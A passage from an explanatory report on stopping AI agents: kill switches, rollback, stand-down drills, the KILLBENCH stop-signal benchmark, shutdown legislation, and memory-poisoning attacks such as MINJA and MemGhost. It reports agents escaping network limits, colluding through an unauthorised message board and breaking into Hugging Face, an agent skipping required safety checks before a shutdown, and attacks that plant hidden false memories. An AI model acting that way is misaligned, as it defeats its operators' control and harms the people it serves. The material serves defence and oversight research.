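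Ariel Parnes of Mitiga makes a different criticism in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*: "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". A company has to notice the harm and identify the right agent before a kill switch can help.

### Half-finished work and rollback

A stop may interrupt an agent between two steps that belong together. Suppose the refund agent has sent £38 to the customer but has not yet marked order 4417 as refunded. When the shop restarts the agent, it finds an open complaint and an order not marked as refunded, so it sends the £38 again. The payment service's running total would catch this, provided the shop kept that total separately from the order record.

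A safe state is one in which the shop can leave its systems without causing further harm. A refund is in a safe state if the money has gone out and the order record shows it, or if neither has happened. The harness could let a payment in progress finish before halting the agent, as long as the wait has a short limit. Other systems need a different safe state. Freezing a telecoms agent and the network halfway through a routing change could cut off customers, so returning to the last working configuration may be safer.

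Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has passed a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. For example, a shop can easily cancel a refund that is still queued, but once the refund is complete, it can only ask for the money back.

Rollback means restoring files or records to an earlier state. Several tools for building or running agents offer checkpoints for this purpose, and *Safe to Resume?* (2026) cites the documentation for CrewAI, Hermes Agent and Google's Gemini CLI. Restoring one system but not others can create new errors. If the shop restores its order database to its one o'clock copy, it also erases the record of every legitimate refund since then. The bank has already paid those customers, but the database shows them as still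 waiting. The shop must therefore compare the restored records with the payment ledger before any agent reads them.

Rollback can't recall an email, and it does not remove harmful notes from the agent's persistent memory unless the checkpoint includes them.

### When to restart

Restarting the refund agent too early could repeat the incident within minutes, because the email that misled it is still in the inbox. The shop would first need to quarantine that email, correct whatever rule allowed the payments, and issue new credentials instead of reactivating the old ones.

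Under the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, operators should also confirm before restarting agents that monitors, logs, egress allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work, The Vanguard USA reports. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that work should resume only when leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. These conditions are not specific to laboratories.

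OpenAI went through such a restart after July 2026, when agents in its internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first restored a more limited and secure way to run code. Its staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls and others needed further changes. A smaller company could also restart in stages, letting its agents read and draft again before any of them can make payments.

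### Stand-down drills

An organisation that has never used its kill switch doesn't know whether it works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access systems and have stopped all activity. It recommends that organisations pass this test before giving agents any access, and that they test agents while they are working as a team.

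The July incident is an argument for testing them together. According to Homeland Security News Wire, an investigation by the nonprofit METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These were research agents with reduced safeguards, so the numbers are weak evidence about ordinary deployments. But a test that stopped one agent at a time would not have shown whether the others would carry on its work.

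Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a drill for broadband companies. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a vendor notification and an account update that are still in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Because a green light on a dashboard does not count as proof, someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

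Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes the failure such a drill should catch. In a hypothetical military logistics system, an operator suspends the AI's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen shows that the order was acknowledged, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

The refund agent's drill could use dummy orders in both payment services, a few queued refunds and a working sub-agent. After the stop, an employee would try every old token from another machine and check that each service refuses it. The most useful figure would be the time between the stop command and the last refund in either ledger. The shop could compare that time with the token's lifetime and work out how much money the delay would have cost.

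The drill should include an agent instructed to ignore stop requests. Homeland Security News Wire discusses making sure that agents will obey, but a switch outside the agent should work just as well when they don't. If every agent in the drill stops when asked, the drill could pass even if revocation had failed.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. That is quick for people who have to work out what is happening, but the hypothetical euro refunds would cost €60,000 in that time.

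### KILLBENCH and signals from outside

A website owner may need to stop an agent that somebody else runs. The owner cannot end its process or revoke its model access, but can put text on the page for the agent to read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often such text makes a malicious agent stop.

The benchmark has 550 harmful requests across eight scenarios, such as collecting personal data, harassing people and scanning a site for vulnerabilities. Each request uses one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. One request has the agent help a supposed wedding planner who wants every name, email address and phone number on a site. The researchers put a stop signal on the second page the agent visited and recorded whether the agent halted immediately, after doing part of the harm, or never.

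The tests covered Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen variant with its safety training removed. Some agents read only text, while others also saw images. Some had a system prompt telling them to ignore any stop signal on a page.

The halt rates below are averages across the models and types of agent. They exclude trials in which the agent refused on its own before reaching the signal. The last column shows the percentage of 250 harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 still completed with the signal present, compared with 78.7% without it.

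| Signal | Halted at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard, hidden text that an automated search selected | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal notice citing computer misuse laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised to trigger refusals | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best single result was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against an image-reading agent based on Grok-4.3. But the averages for different models ranged from 8.9% for Gemma4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2. Telling the agent to ignore stop signals weakened every method. With Grok-4.3, the share of trials in which AutoGuard halted the agent immediately fell from 71.3% to 31.1%. The legal notice stopped the variant without safety training in only 0.16% of trials, while AutoGuard stopped it in 39.5%.

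None of these signals distinguished well between harmful and harmless agents. The handwritten command stopped almost every agent that read it, including those doing legitimate work. AutoGuard did somewhat better because its search favoured text that led a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate, but it still reduced the number of harmless tasks GPT-5.2 completed by nearly three-quarters. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only where harm is concentrated, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk exports.

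Halt rates in deployment would probably be lower than these, because every agent that reached the second page saw the signal. A deployed agent might never visit the page or might drop the text from its context. The researchers ran each combination once and measured only whether the agent stopped, because the signal might have disrupted an agent's work without halting it.

A stop signal placed in a page's text is a benign prompt injection. An agent can ignore it, so it is not a true kill switch, and training models to resist injections may make them more likely to ignore it. If a malicious agent visits a shop's website, the shop would do better to end the agent's session and block its account. The shop also has no reason to rely on such text to stop its own refund agent.

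### Is a kill switch only a last resort?

According to the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, the security company Check Point argues that organisations should seldom need to stop an agent. The company distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that pursue their task too persistently. It wants hijacked agents to be stopped immediately and automatically, because people cannot react fast enough. It considers overly persistent agents much more common, and would rather guide them back to their task. Stopping them would leave a software migration or a customer's request unfinished, and staff who are interrupted too often may start to bypass the safeguards.

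Check Point calls its alternative "agentic steering". Software compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. In the company's own experiment, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as without protection. ETN gives no figures and notes that the experiment was done in a research setting and did not test a commercial product. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the result.

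*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some independent academic support. It describes a system that records an agent's data flows in database tables and checks them against written policies as the agent runs. When an action breaks a policy, the agent receives feedback suited to that policy and situation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than without a defence.

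*RAIL Guard* (2026) found a smaller benefit. Its guardrails reduced unsafe tool use from 10.6% to 7.1%, while task completion stayed between 34% and 38%. In 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, it never switched to a different unsafe call. This is encouraging for operators who worry that a refusal will push an agent towards a more powerful tool. However, with only 31 cases, the true rate of such switches could be as high as about 9%.

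Redirection suits an agent that has made one bad proposal. If the refund agent tries to refund order 5203, the harness can refuse and remind it that the task concerns order 4417. But a payment service often can't distinguish a hijacked agent from an overeager one. A hijacked agent still has the attacker's text in its context after the correction, and correcting the agent won't stop a second service that already holds a token. The shop could therefore redirect the agent after the first refusal and stop it after repeated refusals or any sign that it has obtained access outside its task.

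Stopping more agents at once causes more disruption. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the manual button as a last resort that typically halts everything. Pausing one complaint until morning delays one customer by a few hours, so the shop can do it on weak evidence. Halting every agent it runs would interrupt all their work, so Check Point's caution makes more sense there.

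## Shutdown by the model provider or by government order

An operator can stop its own agent, but the underlying model usually runs on the provider's servers and may serve thousands of other companies. The provider can stop the model from answering, suspend a customer's account, slow the service or withdraw a model from everyone. It can do so even if the operator hasn't noticed a problem or is causing it.

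### What a provider can and cannot stop

If the model provider suspended the shop's account, the refund agent and every other agent the shop runs on that account would be unable to choose any further action. Limiting how often the account can call the model would disrupt legitimate work less. The refund for the broken kettle took four calls, so an account limited to eight calls a minute could handle about two such complaints a minute, which would give staff more time to find the fault.

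Withdrawing a model is the broadest measure, and Anthropic had to take it in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer because, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the shutdown came late that Friday evening. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

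The shutdown was fast but much broader than the order required. A provider can cut off one group of customers only if it already knows who belongs to that group.

Like OpenAI's Control Room, these measures cut off only the model. The shop's credentials would stay valid, and work already handed to other software, such as the euro refunds, could continue. The harness might also switch to another company's model when the first one stops responding. That is a sensible precaution against outages, but it would also keep the agent running after a shutdown meant to stop it. A provider that also hosts the harness can shut that down too, but it still can't cancel a refund in the payment service's queue.

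Providers have even less control over models they have released openly. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on their own computers. The provider can stop offering the download but can't switch off existing copies, whoever is using them. OpenAI (2026) reported that when agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used its own open-source models to begin containing the intrusion and reconstructing what had happened. No outside provider could have cut off those models during the response.

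### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on shutdown powers on 23 July 2026. Their main reason, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), is that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene.

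The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, if they earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions, including the dollar thresholds, within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

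The shop would fall far short of qualifying. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith reads the bill as aimed at frontier developers and the first companies to build systems on their models.

A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
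- shut the system down

The bill would only require the department to consider a graduated response, although Lieu's office says the bill would establish one. The measures listed in the bill include slowing the system, disabling a single capability, suspending or shutting down the system, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

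The department could order a company to act after any of these incidents, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

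The definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it might cover the invoice agent that renews a subscription nobody asked it to renew. However, the order would have to be proportionate, so an error that minor should not lead to a national shutdown.

Before issuing an order, the department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred", so it could not act on an imminent danger alone. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary act on an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Orders under that bill could also restrict a model's development and internal use.

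A company that receives an order under the Kill Switch Act must preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify operators and users as far as is practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance itself, for example by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

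Violating the act could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company with just $500 million in qualifying revenue would owe that much after 25 days. A provider earning many times that could afford to defy the order for much longer.

### Would the July 2026 incident have counted?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the problem behind the June withdrawal. But Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' involvement. The sponsors could not have written that draft in response to the disclosures, and its definitions do not fit the incident well.

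The main obstacle to a shutdown order is the bill's exclusion for testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the break-in may not have qualified for one because it began during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability. The exclusion arguably doesn't apply, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could say its evaluation was that kind of testing.

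Some of the earlier misconduct may have fallen outside the exclusion because it happened during training, which is not obviously the same as testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found unauthorised ways to communicate and reach the internet during training runs in May and June.

Another problem is that the bill's coverage rules may exclude models like those involved. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it had no outside users and no revenue. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the bill would have excluded it for its lack of revenue rather than its computing cost. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but even a model on sale might not be covered at first. If the $500 million must come from the particular model, a model launched this year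 would not qualify yet, because it had no revenue last year. If the sum covers all of a company's qualifying models, a large provider's new release would be covered immediately. The bill should be clear about which rule applies, because people know least about how new models behave.

The June withdrawal does not fit the bill's definitions any better. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find security flaws. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to harm. Misuse of a model that follows its user's instructions would not normally meet any of the four definitions, unless it resulted in unintended conduct on the scale of ten deaths or $100 million.

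Evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and without the testing exclusion, a company might run fewer tests to avoid reporting every success to the government. Congress could keep the exclusion and still cover the Hugging Face break-in by limiting it to conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment.

### Where the bills stand

Neither chamber has passed a kill switch bill. In late November the House bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse and have to be reintroduced. His prospects may improve in the next Congress, since House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats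 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which AI proposals could make it into final legislation.

In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect it to move forward. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee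 to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the companies would decide whether to use it.

### The European Union's stop button

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a stop mechanism for each high-risk AI system. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". For an agent that makes payments, this rules out stopping after it sends money but before it records the payment.

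Article 14 applies to agents based on how they are used, regardless of their size or how much computing they need. The refund agent would probably fall outside it. If the same shop used an agent to rank job applicants, or to assess whether a customer could afford to pay in instalments, that agent would normally be high-risk, because recruitment and creditworthiness are on the act's list of sensitive uses. The list also includes some uses in education, policing and critical infrastructure. Separate provisions cover AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

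These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An operator with a high-risk agent has time to build the stop mechanism, but should probably include it in the design now, because a safe halt depends on how the agent's tools record their work.

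### The dispute over mandatory kill switches

Supporters of the House bill want the government's authority settled before an emergency. The June withdrawal is good evidence for their position, because officials who wanted to restrict a model had to use export law, which depends on customers' nationality, and they gave Anthropic no specific details of their concern in the letter. Anthropic disagreed with the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. The Kill Switch Act would supply some of that process, but it would not repeal the export powers, so officials could still use them to avoid the new law's conditions.

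Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that a government order would help much. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July incident supports his point about speed, because Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI's teams made contact. So does the bill itself, which would give companies 15 days to report an incident. But it would also require companies to have a working switch before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's training run in September, which was expected to stop automatically and didn't, suggests that even a leading laboratory can't be assumed to have one.

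A related objection is that no single switch exists. Bhargava notes that a company can no longer simply unplug the systems it depends on, because they run elsewhere. An order to one provider would not affect another provider's models or downloaded copies of an open model. The reply is that the bill would require each company to control only its own system, which is still worthwhile when that system is causing the harm. Operators would still need their own stop procedures.

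Shutting down a widely used model would also interrupt services unrelated to the problem. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it recalled in June. The bill's graduated measures and provision for backups could limit the disruption, but the department only has to consider them. The shop would do better to prepare for a sudden loss of its model, whether from an order or an ordinary outage. It could send complaints to employees or keep a second model ready. A replacement may be easier to manipulate, so the shop should first test it with the same tools and limits.

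Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal standard and stop competing to exceed it. Customers may partly prevent this. Bhargava says companies are already asking AI vendors for kill-switch provisions in their contracts, though no law requires them. A small shop has less bargaining power than a bank and may have to accept whatever switch its provider offers.

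The risk of misuse is harder to answer. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the sitting administration would decide when to use the power. An official could threaten a company with a shutdown for political reasons. The bill's defenders can cite the required finding of an incident, the report to Congress and the right to go to court. But the officials the department must consult serve the same president, and an appeal would not suspend the order, so a provider could lose weeks of business before winning in court.

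Kennedy's approach avoids that danger by leaving the switch with the companies, but a company may hesitate to shut down a product that earns it billions. One compromise would let the government order an immediate shutdown for a few days but require a court's approval to extend it.

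## How agent memory works and how harmful content gets into it

When the shop restarts its refund agent after a shutdown, the harness reloads the agent's saved notes. A false note can make the agent repeat the mistake that led to the shutdown, even if the agent has new credentials and a different model.

### One session's context and what outlasts it

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, which holds its reasoning and actions on the current request, from its long-term memory, which holds records of earlier requests. Short-term memory is part of the context, which the harness can discard once the request is finished. Anything the agent will need later must therefore be saved to long-term memory.

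A long task may exceed the amount of text the model accepts, so many harnesses replace the older part of the context with a summary, a step called compaction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, warns that this summary can carry harmful text from the context into persistent memory.

Agents keep persistent memory in several forms, and one agent may use more than one of them:

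| Store | What the refund agent might keep there | How it returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Notes files | "Courier claims take five working days" | The harness loads the main files in every session |
| A database searched by similarity | Short notes on thousands of complaints | The harness retrieves the few notes closest in meaning to the new email |
| User profiles | A customer's language and preferred form of refund | The harness adds the profile when that customer writes |
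| Records of past runs | The steps the agent took for an earlier broken kettle, and the customer's rating | The harness retrieves runs that began with a similar request, as examples to follow |

The type of store influences how many later sessions a false entry affects. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its memory in a folder of text files. A false line in one of its core files enters the context of every later session, whatever the task, while one in an ordinary dated note may go unused until a search returns it.

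### The path of a single note

Suppose a customer writes that her broken kettle was a gift, so this time she would rather have a refund than store credit. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of an office email assistant, the agent could save the exact text, a summary, a list of extracted facts or a record of the steps it took. In the kettle example, the model proposes saving "Prefers refunds to store credit", and the harness writes that note to the memory store. The agent may also tag the note and link it to related ones.

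In a database searched by similarity, a second model converts the note into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new email arrives, software converts it in the same way and compares it with the stored notes. A common measure is cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)
```

Here q is the list for the new email and m is the list for a stored note. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size, so only their direction counts. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. An email at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a note at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.60 against a note at (0, 1), so the harness would rank the first note higher. The agents that Dong and colleagues tested retrieved the three to five closest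 records.

This formula does not account for whether a note is true, who supplied it or how old it is, so a false note about kettles scores as well as an accurate one.

Months later, the same customer writes that a toaster doesn't fit her kitchen. The harness retrieves the note and the agent offers her money, although she would have been happy with store credit. The note left out the words "this time" and her reason for them. The mistake costs the shop little, but an employee who read the note could not tell what she had written.

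### Why memory is harder to control than a file

An agent's model often chooses what to save to memory, and it does so while processing text from strangers. When an employee saves a file to a shared drive, by contrast, a person has chosen to keep it and the system can record who that was. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes agents that combine user messages, tool results, retrieved documents and old memories in one context, then write to memory without any check. If a document contains a sentence phrased like a user's request to remember something, the agent may save it although the user never asked.

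Summarising then removes the record of where the text came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model condenses a session into a note, and the agent in a later session treats outside text in that note as the user's history, a workflow rule or a confirmation the user has already given. In the paper's synthetic tests, 93.3% of attacks succeeded when Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, condensed the notes.

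Forbidding an agent to save instructions while letting it save facts doesn't keep out all harmful content. Both are sentences in the same store, and a fact can have the effect of an instruction. If the shop's rules promise a full refund on recalled products, a filter that looks for commands would let through the false statement "this kettle is under recall", which is enough to cause a refund.

Copies also make harmful content harder to remove. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler discusses MemoryTrap, a method for compromising the memory of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Before the vulnerability was fixed, a single poisoned item could spread to other sessions, other users and sub-agents. An operator who deletes the original has to find those copies too, and a search for the original wording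 will miss any that a model has paraphrased.

### Two mistakes by Microsoft's Azure agent

Harmful content can get into memory without an attacker. During one investigation, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent found a credential in a customer's code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The credential also spread to sub-agents and investigation notes.

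The note was well meant, but anyone who could read the memory could still use the credential. The customer could make every copy useless by replacing the credential, but would first have to learn that the copies existed. Microsoft observes that nobody's procedures for replacing credentials cover an agent's memory or its investigation summaries.

In the other case, the agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its resources. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped and asked a person, but it matched the situation to a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down. It had the authority to do this, and the approval policy did not intercept the path it used.

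According to Microsoft, the remembered shutdown had been safe. The agent's mistake was using that memory in place of two checks on a different machine, so reviewing the memory for false entries would not have prevented it.

An agent can also learn a bad general rule from accurate records. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models records of past actions and the feedback each had received, followed by a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the kind of action that had worked well before, although it now harmed the user or the business. In one of the paper's examples, a service agent has learned to associate refunds with good ratings and offers them to customers who haven't asked.

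The refund agent's records could easily contain the same pattern, since customers seldom give a bad rating for getting their money back. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often this would happen, because Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand to include a misleading pattern. They report similar results when the records built up through simulated conversations.

Memories that have nothing to do with a later request can also make an agent less likely to refuse it. In one test, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before.

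### A false rule in the refund agent's memory

An attacker can produce such errors on purpose. On Monday, somebody emails the shop to ask when a kettle will arrive. The email also contains a passage, worded like a staff notice, saying that the shop now gives a full refund for any complaint about this model. The agent answers the delivery question and pays no refund, because nobody has asked for one. When the case closes, it saves a summary that includes "This kettle: full refund for any complaint" but doesn't mention that the rule came from a stranger's email.

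On Thursday, a different customer reports a scratched lid. The harness retrieves Monday's note because both concern complaints about the same kettle. The agent proposes a full refund instead of a new lid, and the shop's policy allows it.

The false recall notice described earlier led to the same overpayment, but only when the agent read the hostile product page. Here, the shop could still lose money on Thursday even if it deleted Monday's email on Tuesday. An attacker who had bought kettles through several accounts could collect the refunds by sending complaints that contain nothing suspicious.

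The delay also weakens any check that examines one session at a time, because the hostile email arrives in Monday's session and the harmful action happens in Thursday's. Meta's Agents Rule of Two could miss the attack too, since it counts an agent's capabilities within a session. An agent that reads only trusted sources on Thursday may still load a note based on a stranger's email from Monday, and the operator would have to count that note as untrusted content.

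### MINJA: poisoning a memory that users share

Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory just by sending queries. Early research on poisoned memory had mostly assumed that the attacker could edit the memory store directly. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents whose users share one store of past runs. In their medical example, the attacker wants the agent to fetch patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A.

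The attacker asks normal questions about patient A and adds a false explanation for why the agent should look under patient B. The agent follows the explanation and saves the run. Over further queries, the attacker shortens the explanation until the store contains runs in which a plain question about A leads to B's data. When a genuine user asks about A, the harness retrieves those runs as examples, and the agent copies their reasoning.

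The tests used a medical records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, each based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries planted a harmful record, and 76.8% of later test queries led the agent to the reasoning the attacker wanted. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

These agents had very few genuine records in memory alongside the planted ones. Their stores began empty or with four records, and each attack of 10 or 15 queries ran alongside only 30 to 50 harmless ones. In a further test on one medical dataset, raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. On the other medical dataset and the shopping agent, the rate stayed above 80%. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* mentions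 a January 2026 paper that attributes MINJA's high rates to idealised conditions.

A shop with years of genuine complaints on file may therefore be harder to attack this way, particularly if the complaints resemble one another. It would be most vulnerable when a product is new and the agent's memory holds few genuine complaints about it.

### MemGhost: poisoning an agent with one email

MINJA's attacker has to be a user of the agent and can watch how it responds. In MemGhost, which Zhang and colleagues presented in July 2026, the attacker only has to send one email to a person whose agent reads the inbox, and receives no feedback. The attack counts as a success only if the agent saves the false memory, gives no sign of this in its visible reply, and behaves differently in a later session because of the memory.

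The researchers trained a small language model to write such emails by testing each one on a simulated agent and scoring the result. They multiplied a score for how well the false memory had entered the store by a score that rose as the agent's reply disclosed less. An email that changed nothing in memory received zero. An email that reached only a searchable note received a fifth of the memory score available for reaching a core file.

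They then tested the finished emails on real agent software with a working mail server, mixing each one with harmless messages. Some runs were in the foreground, where a user asked the agent to check the inbox. Others were in the background, where a scheduler started the agent with no user present. The results for 56 false memories that the researchers had not used in training were:

| Model | Saved the false memory, background | Whole attack succeeded, background | Whole attack succeeded, foreground |
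|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

The two Claude models ran on Anthropic's Claude Code developer kit and the others on OpenClaw. Five simpler, handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a test using only such attacks would have made both models look safe.

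MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases, so its low foreground result is less reassuring than it looks. The result was low because the model tended to print its reasoning in the reply, where the user could see what had happened.

Changing the agent software or the type of memory store made little difference. With GPT-5.4 in the background, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, two other personal agents. When the researchers replaced OpenClaw's files with Mem0, a database searched by similarity, the attack succeeded 85.7% of the time.

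The headline rates probably overstate the risk somewhat. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which the false memory, placed directly in OpenClaw's store, made GPT-5.4 misbehave. If none of the discarded cases would have worked, the 87.5% rate would fall to about 47% across the full set. But a careful attacker could filter cases the same way in advance, so the higher figure is still relevant. Each test also began with a fresh workspace and the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may resist these emails better.

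Like MemGhost's targets, the refund agent is vulnerable because it reads email from anyone, often with no employee watching. If it keeps all complaints in one store, it also has the weakness that MINJA exploits, because one customer's text can affect another customer's case.

### Attempts in real use

Companies have already tried to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic had found 50 distinct prompts written to do this. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

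Most of these attempts used a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. Free software made the buttons easy to add.

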